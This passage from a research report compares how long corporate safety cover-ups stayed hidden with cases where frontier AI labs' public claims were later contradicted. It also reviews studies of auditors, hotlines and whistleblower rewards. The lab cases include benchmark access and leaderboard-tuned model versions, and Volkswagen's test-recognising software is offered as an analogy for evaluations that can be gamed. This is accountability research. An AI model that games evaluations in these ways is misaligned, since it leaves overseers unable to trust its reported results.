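Customers had little chance of discovering any of this by using the products. A Nate user who received the right shoes could not tell whether software or a person had ordered them. An AI lab would find it harder to fake a model that answers millions of questions within seconds using hidden workers, because people could not answer that fast. It could more easily exaggerate AI's share of its research work, since outsiders see only the results.

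### The dates compared

The delays below run from the earliest known misleading claim, or from the first finding that the company should have reported.

| Company | Insiders knew | Misleading claims or silence began | Public learned | Delay | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 2006 | November 2007 | September 2015 | Nearly 8 years | University researchers, regulators and an employee |
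| General Motors | 2002 (loose switch); spring 2012 (airbag link) | June 2005 | February 2014 | Nearly 9 years, or 20 months from spring 2012 | GM, after a victim's lawyer found evidence |
| Takata | About 2000 | About 2000 | November 2014 | About 14 years | Former employees and the *New York Times* |
| Theranos | 2010, by the prosecutors' dating | 2010 | October 2015 | More than 5 years | Former employees and the *Wall Street Journal* |
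| DuPont | 1981 | 1981 | March 2001 | About 20 years | A farmer's lawyer |
| Nate | By 2021 | By 2021 | June 2022 | Probably over a year | The Information |
| Presto | By 2022 | November 2021 | December 2023 | About 2 years | The company's own filings |
| Delphia | 2019 | 2019 | March 2024 | More than 4 years | The SEC |

Some of these dates are debatable. For example, Takata's 2008 recall had already shown that a few thousand of its inflators were dangerous, but not that the company had been hiding test results.

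### What brought the problems to light

A cheap independent test did the most damage to Volkswagen. The university needed only three cars and some portable equipment, and regulators could repeat the work. But such cars had been on public roads for about five years before the university tested them, so a claim that anyone can check may still go unchecked for a long time. Claims about frontier AI models should be checked sooner, since testing a model costs far less and many more people are doing it.

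Exposure also depends on the type of test. US regulators used a published driving routine, so the software could recognise it. The road tests revealed the problem because the cars behaved differently on the road than in the laboratory. Similarly, a lab's claim about a released model is easier to check with tests that are new to both the lab and the model.

Some Theranos patients got a second test elsewhere, and one who had tested positive for HIV then received two negative results. But every laboratory makes occasional mistakes, so a single wrong result proves little about a company's overall accuracy. Someone had to compare many results, and Theranos held most of them. Similarly, if an AI lab says its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, one dangerous answer doesn't show that the figure is false.

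Accidents gave outsiders physical evidence and a reason to sue. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, which is how Bilott got DuPont's files. But accidents rarely exposed a problem quickly. The first fatal Ion crash described in GM's agreement happened in July 2004, almost ten years before the recall.

Insiders did the most to expose problems when they spoke to someone outside the company. Engineers at Volkswagen and staff at Theranos objected internally, and their bosses overruled them. Having many people know about a problem also did little to make exposure more likely. As Volkswagen prepared to confess, about 40 employees of the company and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of files, and many of them had presumably known something about the emissions-cheating software. Dozens of people at a lab could likewise know for years that a claim is false without the public hearing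 about it.

A regulator that can block sales also has an advantage over one that can only ask questions. Volkswagen kept giving false explanations until it risked being barred from selling its next models in the United States.

### What kept them hidden

Rare harm is hard to distinguish from bad luck. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the death toll from GM's faulty ignition switch at 124, far more than the 15 GM had acknowledged in its agreement with prosecutors. Even 124 deaths is at most about one per 16,000 cars, spread over a decade and many police districts. In 2007, a police officer and a university crash team both linked the key's position to an airbag failure, but the cars stayed on the road for seven more years.

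If a lab skips a test for a rare catastrophe, there may still be no accidents to investigate, so a lack of accidents gives outsiders almost no evidence that the lab ran the test.

Takata and DuPont hid their problems the longest, and both companies held nearly all the important data. Carmakers relied on Takata's test reports, and people living near DuPont's plant did not know that the company was testing their water. Outsiders could buy Volkswagen's cars and Theranos's tests, and both companies' secrets came out sooner. This is weak evidence that outsiders expose misleading claims about released models faster than those about a lab's internal work, since it comes from only four cases.

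Settlements can also keep a problem hidden, because they usually end a case before a trial makes the evidence public. GM's lawyers recommended settling the Georgia case partly because the victim's lawyer could show how long the company had known about the problem. GM's staff already had the same evidence, so the settlement didn't stop the recall, but the public waited another five months for it.

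Partial admissions also helped some companies hide problems. In their early recalls, Takata and Honda blamed particular batches and production problems, which made the rest of the inflators look safe. After Volkswagen admitted that its smaller diesel engines had illegal software, it still denied that the larger ones did. It reversed that denial 17 days later, and the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records its admission that the software had been in all its US 3-litre diesel models since 2009. A lab that publishes one embarrassing result may be unusually honest, or it may have published only the part that was about to come out.

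### How far the cases generalise

We can't infer from these cases how long product-safety secrets usually last. They are better evidence of how a secret can last than of how often one does. Each became famous partly because it ran for years and involved deaths or enormous sums of money. A company that exaggerated a test result and corrected itself within a month would rarely attract a prosecution or a congressional report, so the list probably overstates the typical delay among exposed secrets. Known-cases bias has the opposite effect, because the list leaves out secrets that were never exposed.

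Some more systematic figures exist, but they measure different delays. In 2013, GM showed its regulator that its average time from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall had fallen from 160 days in 2008 to 84 days in 2012. But the ignition switch spent about 804 days under formal investigation before it entered the recall process. The averages covered only problems that ended in a recall, so they would have excluded any defect that engineers had wrongly dismissed. GM also presented the figures to reassure a regulator that had accused it of acting slowly.

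Medicine has a larger dataset. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) reviewed 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects. The median time from the first reported side effect to the first withdrawal was six years, with no consistent improvement over the decades. This delay mostly measures how long people took to act on a warning rather than how long a company hid one, because the first report was often already public and a drug can stay on sale for good reasons while doctors debate whether it caused the harm.

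No dataset appears to track many product defects from the day insiders learned of them to the day the public did. Building one would be difficult because the date insiders learned of a defect usually comes from internal messages that investigators see only after a scandal breaks.

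## Experiments on auditors, hotlines and whistleblower rewards

The history of a scandal can show who exposed it, but not whether a different kind of auditor or a reward for employees would have exposed it sooner. Learning that requires comparing similar companies under different rules. The best such comparison concerns auditors of factory pollution. Studies of whistleblower rewards and retaliation use changes in the law instead of true experiments, and the evidence on company hotlines is mostly descriptive.

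### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The scheme has some strict safeguards on paper. An audit firm may not audit the same factory for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports.

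Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the readings unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably reporting some measurements they hadn't taken.

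The economists worked with the regulator to try out new rules. Of 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, a random 233 got the new rules for two years and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
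- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old rules. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The re-checks put 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

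The pattern was similar across all eight pollutants in the comparison. The table gives approximate shares, worked out from the economists' estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the re-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 85% |

The last row assumes that every violation an auditor reported was real. If so, about a third of the readings that auditors passed under the old rules were over the limit, compared with about one in 12 under the new rules.

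Auditors had two reasons to report falsely under the old rules. Factories could shop around for a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. An auditor who had agreed on the result beforehand could also save money by not measuring anything.

The false readings probably clustered just under the limit because a narrow pass would attract less attention than a very low reading, which auditors would also have had to support by taking and documenting proper samples. The re-checks ruled out more innocent explanations, such as factories cleaning up just enough to pass or the regulator setting the limit at a level they could barely meet. In either case, the true readings would also have clustered just under the limit.

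In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The economists compared each of these firms with itself and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the experiment.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately.

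About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under 1.5 times the limit.

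### Which parts would work for audits of AI labs

AI evaluators face a similar conflict of interest. A lab can usually decide which outsiders test a model before release and on what terms, so an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access to the next model. This is a reason to give a favourable evaluation less weight than an unfavourable one, though it doesn't mean that AI evaluators invent results, as many of Gujarat's auditors did.

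Paying evaluators from a common fund that labs finance but don't control looks like the easiest part to copy. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and each would need time to learn a lab's systems. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year.

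One advantage of a small market is that its evaluators are well known, so they have more reputation to lose. But the economists warn that even very concentrated US audit markets have not produced reliably good reports without regulatory oversight.

Re-checks work only for claims that someone can measure twice. A second team with access to the same version of a model can send it the same dangerous requests and count the refusals, much as an engineering college can take another water sample. Re-checks can't settle whether a model is safe, because competent experts may disagree about the same results, so there would be no second reading from which to calculate an accuracy bonus. An auditor could still re-check the evidence behind the judgement, for example by confirming that the lab ran every test it listed and that the logs match the published scores.

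Advance notice can make even measurements misleading. Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits, so a factory could run its pollution controls during the visit and switch them off afterwards. A lab likewise knows which version of a model it is giving an evaluator, and when. Unannounced tests of the version that customers use would be harder to prepare for.

Accurate audits reduced pollution most where heavy penalties were likely to follow. If nobody can penalise a lab for what an honest evaluation finds, the public may be better informed, but the lab has less reason to change its behaviour.

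### Company hotlines

Many employees who notice misconduct could report it inside the company first. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to give employees an anonymous way to report accounting concerns. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested how well companies' reporting hotlines work by sending four invented concerns to nearly 250 companies.

*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes 2018), an earlier version of the study, describes the method in more detail. The companies were a random sample of large and medium-sized listed US firms. The messages went through web forms or email over two months in 2017 and asked for advice about possible bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. In the financial example, employees were holding back invoices. Each company received the messages in random order so that they would not all arrive together.

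One in five companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a broken link or an email address that bounced. At one company, the person who answered the hotline told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report. Another company's anonymous email hotline accepted messages only from staff email accounts.

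Thirty-three companies, or 13%, openly discouraged anonymous reports. Companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were more likely to do this. They may have wanted names to investigate faster, but this could also keep frightened employees quiet.

Once a message got through, about 90% of companies responded within two weeks. This is evidence that most companies don't ignore their hotlines. It is weaker evidence that they investigate well, because Soltes sent no follow-up information and could not see what happened inside the companies.

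The advice varied a lot. In the bribery example, the message described a city councillor who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school and who might later influence zoning decisions affecting the company. Of the 46 companies that gave a direct answer without asking for more details, about half said yes and half said no.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million real reports from over 1,000 listed US companies that used the same hotline provider. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination. Only 0.7% concerned accounting and finance, which is roughly a dozen per company over the whole period.

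Companies with more internal reports later had fewer major lawsuits and lower government fines. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years.

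Internal reports may help managers fix problems before anyone sues. But the evidence is correlational, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The effect probably also depends on what managers do with a report. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory experiment, tested systems that punished misconduct mildly and hesitantly.

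Even a good hotline might make exposure less likely, because a lab that learns of a wrong test score through it may fix the test for the next model without correcting the published claim. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that heavier use of internal reporting systems was associated with more reports to regulators. A lab whose hotline is used heavily may therefore be better run than one whose hotline is rarely used, but no more likely to have its misleading claims exposed.

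Soltes's method would be easy to use on labs, since anyone with access to the hotline can check whether the link works and whether somebody replies. It would not show whether a hotline can handle a complaint about the lab's main safety claims. Harassment complaints usually go to people who were not involved, but a complaint that a system card understates a risk may go to the executives who approved the card. Anonymity is also harder to preserve when only a dozen people know about a test, because a detailed report could identify its author even if the software does not.

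### Paying whistleblowers

Since 2011, the SEC has paid people whose tips help it punish breaches of securities law. When sanctions exceed $1 million, a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected (Berger and Lee, 2022). Berger and Lee's paper, *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, examined whether these rewards made companies more honest.

The programme was hard to evaluate because it applied to all listed US companies at almost the same time. But some states already offered rewards for reporting accounting fraud at companies in which their pension funds had invested. The federal programme changed less for those companies, so if rewards deter fraud, fraud should have fallen more at the others.

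Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* reports that F-scores fell by up to 22% among companies exposed to whistleblower rewards. An F-score uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely they are to contain a serious misstatement. It is a better measure of deterrence than the number of frauds caught, because rewards could increase detection while reducing fraud. But part of the fall could be due to managers getting better at making false accounts look normal.

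Two related studies found effects in the same direction. In an earlier dissertation, Lee estimated that exposure to the state reward laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Wiedman and Zhu also found that the federal programme had a deterrent effect, as the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) indicates.

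Larger rewards also seem to bring in more useful information. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied appeals-court decisions that increased rewards for exposing fraud against the federal government. Whistleblowers then filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, that share would probably have fallen.

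In a laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016, *Whistleblowing*) found that people were more likely to report misconduct if they could earn a reward, if they faced a fine for staying silent, or if someone simply told them to report it. A clear duty to report false safety claims might therefore help at AI labs, although people in an experiment do not risk their careers by reporting.

### Making retaliation less costly

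According to *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), many employees stay silent because they do not know that a regulator has a whistleblower programme. Others doubt that the regulator will investigate, or fear retaliation from their employer.

Fear of retaliation is hard to study because it rarely varies at random. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) instead used large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After these increases, workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid.

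The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, including those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, as one would expect if fear had been keeping people quiet. A lack of complaints is therefore less reassuring at companies where employees are more afraid.

### Rewards and retaliation at AI labs

AI researchers probably fear retaliation too, but they have much more money to lose. Better unemployment benefits would do little for someone who could lose valuable shares in a lab, or who worries that the few other frontier labs won't hire them. Protecting those shares would address the fear more directly.

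Rewards would also have to be large. A 30% share of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which might be less than an employee would lose by leaving. The SEC's rewards cover only breaches of securities law, so they would not apply to a false safety claim that did not matter to investors. The deterrence studies measured accounting fraud, so a 22% fall in an accounting score does not imply a 22% fall in misleading system cards.

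How well whistleblower rewards expose misleading safety claims depends as much on the kind of claim as on the size of the reward. An official with access to a lab's records could confirm a tip that the lab never ran a test it had described. A tip that the lab was too optimistic in calling a risk "low" would be much harder to confirm, and so less likely to earn a reward.

Very large rewards could backfire. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a theoretical model by Zheng and Nan in which a manager finds a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it externally. When the reward for reporting is too high, managers in the model share less information, and serious problems can go unresolved. Nobody appears to have tested this at an AI lab, but a lab can easily restrict who sees the results of a sensitive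 test. If rewards led it to do so, fewer employees could tell that a published claim was false.

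## Frontier labs' claims that were later contradicted

Frontier labs have a shorter record than carmakers or listed companies, but in about a dozen cases somebody has already contradicted a lab's public claim or revealed something the lab had kept quiet. Only some of these cases were misrepresentations. In several, the lab and its critics agree on what happened but disagree about what the lab's words meant.

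### Promises about computing power, documents and restraint

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It publicly promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team ten months after promising it 20% of its computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to 20% and that executives had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had posted a few days before the article that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew reported that a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026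 put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise was so vague that it was hard to break. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team that got 1% to 2% in its first year was on schedule. OpenAI greatly weakened this defence when it disbanded the team with three years to go.

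The timing of the shortfall is some evidence of whether OpenAI meant the promise. Five sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost influence when Altman returned. That would suggest OpenAI meant the promise but later dropped it. Another source said the team had struggled for computing power from the beginning, which would make it more likely that OpenAI never planned to deliver. The public evidence doesn't settle this, so the case counts here as a broken promise, not a proven misrepresentation.

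Broken promises about publishing documents are much easier to spot. In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI published a final framework in August.

In 2023, Google joined other labs in promising the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, only weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported criticism of both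 companies. Anyone could see that the documents were missing, but the labs argued that "release" or "frontier" meant something narrower than critics had assumed.

Critics have made two main charges about Anthropic's commitments. The first is that it broke a promise not to release models more capable than its rivals' best. An early investor, Dustin Moskovitz, and others who spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came away believing that the company would not release such models. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account advanced the frontier. Some Anthropic employees have replied that holding back was a strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment. Whether Anthropic made the promise remains disputed, because the conversations were private and accounts of them differ.

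The second charge is easier to check because it concerns a published text. Anthropic's safety framework of October 2023 committed the company to define tests for the next level of danger before it trained models at the current level, and to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training. The October 2024 version dropped the first commitment, and critics say that neither the announcement nor the list of changes mentioned it. Anthropic acknowledged the change in its next version, in spring 2025, but listed it as if it had just happened. The same critics say that no list of changes ever mentioned the removal of the commitment to plan for a pause.

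A reader who relied on the list of changes would have believed that the old commitment still stood, though anyone could have compared the two versions. A lab is entitled to change its policy, and leaving this change off the list is a fairly small omission, but it misleads readers who use such lists to learn what changed.

Anthropic handled a bigger change more openly. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and argued publicly that stopping on its own would achieve little while rivals continued. Anthropic did not mislead people about the change, though those who had trusted the pledge may feel let down.

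### Claims about testing and review

Microsoft (2023) told the British government in October 2023 that it and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models before their first release. Microsoft said they had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave a different account to the *New York Times*, in an article republished by the NZ Herald. He had heard that Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

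Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that they had used GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, the confirmation came after the New Yorker investigation, which would mean the denial stood for almost two years.

The denial was false, although the spokesperson may have repeated in good faith what colleagues said. The earlier statement to the British government was probably a half-truth, because the companies did review GPT-4 at some point, but a reader would have assumed they did so before any member of the public used it. The claim that the test lacked approval still rests on insiders' accounts. Windows Central summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that also says Microsoft lacked the board's approval, and that one of OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only when an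 employee mentioned it after a board meeting.

Some of the evidence had been public for 18 months before Kokotajlo spoke. Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated November 23, 2022, in which an Indian user complained that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". But only readers who already knew that there should have been a review could have inferred from the post that it was skipped.

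OpenAI's directors may not have had reliable information about its safety processes either. Helen Toner, who voted to fire Altman, said in May 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about those processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, responded that an outside law firm had reviewed the firing and concluded that it was not because of concerns about product safety or security. His response doesn't directly contradict Toner's claim about what the board had been told.

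New information about how a lab tested a model doesn't always contradict the lab's claims. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. The short schedule is unflattering, but OpenAI did not misrepresent it unless the company said or implied that the tests took longer.

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. Other models had solved less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that its contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing this earlier.

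Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper on the day of the o3 announcement. Most people first learned of the support in January 2025 from a contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In reply, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. The two organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that a lab was providing funding, but not which one.

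Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had kept back a set of problems that OpenAI had never seen, to check scores independently. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that the group was still developing this set and had not yet verified OpenAI's 25% score, but thought the score was genuine.

Even without training on the problems, a lab with access to them could test many small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise its score. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development and had looked at the results only after choosing the final version. Nobody seems to have contradicted him. But OpenAI staff had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", which most readers would take to mean that the lab could not see the problems. Failing to mention that access was therefore misleading, even if OpenAI obtained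 the score fairly.

The most recent dispute about testing and safeguards arose from OpenAI's own published documents. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Within a week, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had broken California's new law by not applying them. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act independently for long periods, but it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

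California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The two sides in this dispute mostly agreed on what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what it had promised, so a whistleblower with inside knowledge of the tests could not have settled it.

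### Scores that outsiders could check

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement. Users soon noticed that the model they could download wrote quite differently from the one on the leaderboard.

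Within about three days of the announcement, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version of the model to appeal to human voters. That version had ranked second on the leaderboard, while the ordinary version entered in 32nd place. Meta replied that it experimented with many custom versions, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. The announcement may have been accurate word for word, but it led people to expect a better model than they got, and is among the clearest misleading omissions in the record.

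Outsiders found the discrepancy within days but could not see what had caused it. Nine months later, in January 2026, Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks to get better results.

The o3 score stood longer because OpenAI announced it in December 2024 but did not release the model until April 2025. Epoch then tested the released version and measured about 10%, not 25%. The original figure may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had let the December version use much more computing power, and the released version was a different model tuned for everyday use. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower score close to the one Epoch found. Still, anyone who bought access to o3 because of the 25% would have been disappointed.

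The delay was four months from the announcement and about two days from the release. When a claim is about a model that outsiders can't yet use, the delay from the release is more informative, because outsiders can't start checking the claim before then.

### A security breach that OpenAI did not announce

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's technology. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the police. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* report republished by The Star, reported all this about 15 months after the meeting.

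According to two people familiar with the incident, the executives' reasons were that the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners, and that they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that OpenAI said it had told its board and staff and had fixed the underlying problem.

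OpenAI kept the breach secret, but that was not clearly a misrepresentation. Nothing in the reports shows that OpenAI told the public during those 15 months that it had never had a breach, and it may not have had a legal duty to announce one that involved no personal data. But the theft was relevant to anyone deciding whether OpenAI could keep more dangerous technology safe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher on the Superalignment team, was also worried. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He called the firing politically motivated, and OpenAI said that his concerns had not led to it. He alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the full report came out.

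Everyone at the staff meeting could have told a reporter about the breach, but apparently nobody did for more than a year. This fits the corporate cases, where dozens of people often knew about a problem and the public didn't hear of it.

### Delays by type of claim

The table lists these cases by type. For promises, the time to exposure runs from when the lab stopped keeping them, since the lab may have been sincere until then.

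| Type | Claim or silence | Began | Exposed | Delay | Exposed by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Llama 4's leaderboard score | April 2025 | April 2025 | About 3 days | Users and LMArena | Misleading omission |
| Released model | o3's 25% on FrontierMath | December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 months | Epoch AI | Disputed; the versions differed |
| Process | GPT-5.3-Codex complied with OpenAI's framework | February 2026 | February 2026 | Under a week | The Midas Project | Disputed |
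| Process | FrontierMath was "held out" | November or December 2024 | January 2025 | 1 to 2 months | A contractor and Epoch AI | Misleading omission |
| Process | The safety board reviewed GPT-4 | October 2023 | June 2024 | 7 months | A former employee | Probably a half-truth |
| Process | The Indian test did not use GPT-4 | June 2024 | By 2026 | Up to about 2 years | Journalists, then Microsoft | False; intent unknown |
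| Internal | OpenAI's security breach | Early 2023 | July 2024 | At least 15 months | Insiders and the *New York Times* | Secret, not a proven misrepresentation |
| Intent | xAI's revised framework | May 2025 | May 2025 | Days | The Midas Project | Broken promise |
| Intent | Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | March 2025 | March 2025 | None | Anyone who looked for it | Disputed promise |
| Intent | Anthropic's promise to define tests early | October 2024 | By spring 2025 | Up to 6 months | An outside reader, then Anthropic | Policy changed without notice |
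| Intent | OpenAI's 20% promise | July to November 2023 | May 2024 | 6 to 10 months | Current and former staff | Broken promise |

The delays range from three days to four months for released models, from under a week to about two years for process claims, and from zero to ten months for claims of intent. The only internal case took at least 15 months.

Because there are so few cases, the reasons for the delays are more informative than the ranges. Exposure took days when outsiders could use the model or compare public documents. The Midas Project, for example, needed only a safety framework and a system card to challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, although that was a process claim. When the contradiction depended on facts that only insiders had, exposure took between one month and two years, whatever the type of claim.

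These delays are all much shorter than the five to 20 years it took to expose the carmakers, Theranos and DuPont. This is only weak evidence that the labs' secrets come out faster, because the labs have a short history.

The table also has many more entries for OpenAI than for any other lab. OpenAI may have misled people more often than its rivals, but it was also the most famous lab throughout the period, several of its safety researchers left in 2024, and reporters had written about its internal conflicts since Altman's firing. A lab with loyal staff and less press attention could have misled people just as often and have far fewer entries.

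### Scorecards and the missing denominator

Nobody has a full count of labs' misleading claims to compare these cases with. Several narrower studies have recorded what each lab has published about a fixed list of commitments or disclosures.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government since 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On the promise to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

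The scores in that study depended on what the companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get a zero, and one that published false evidence could score very well. OpenAI ranked first overall even though it had not announced its own breach.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined all its rivals' best practices would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

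Much of the problem was vague wording. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company lists and explains its changes.

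A lab cannot break a promise that it "may" do something, so such promises never add to the count of exposed cases. This biases any comparison of labs, because the lab with the most specific commitments gives its critics the most to check and may end up with the longest list of failures. For example, critics could catch Anthropic dropping a promise about tests because Anthropic had written the promise down.

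The transparency index described earlier gives another rough idea of how much outsiders can't check. Companies scored about 40 out of 100 on average, so a typical company did not adequately disclose around 60 of the 100 items. Outsiders can't contradict a statement that a company has not made, or one with too little detail to test.

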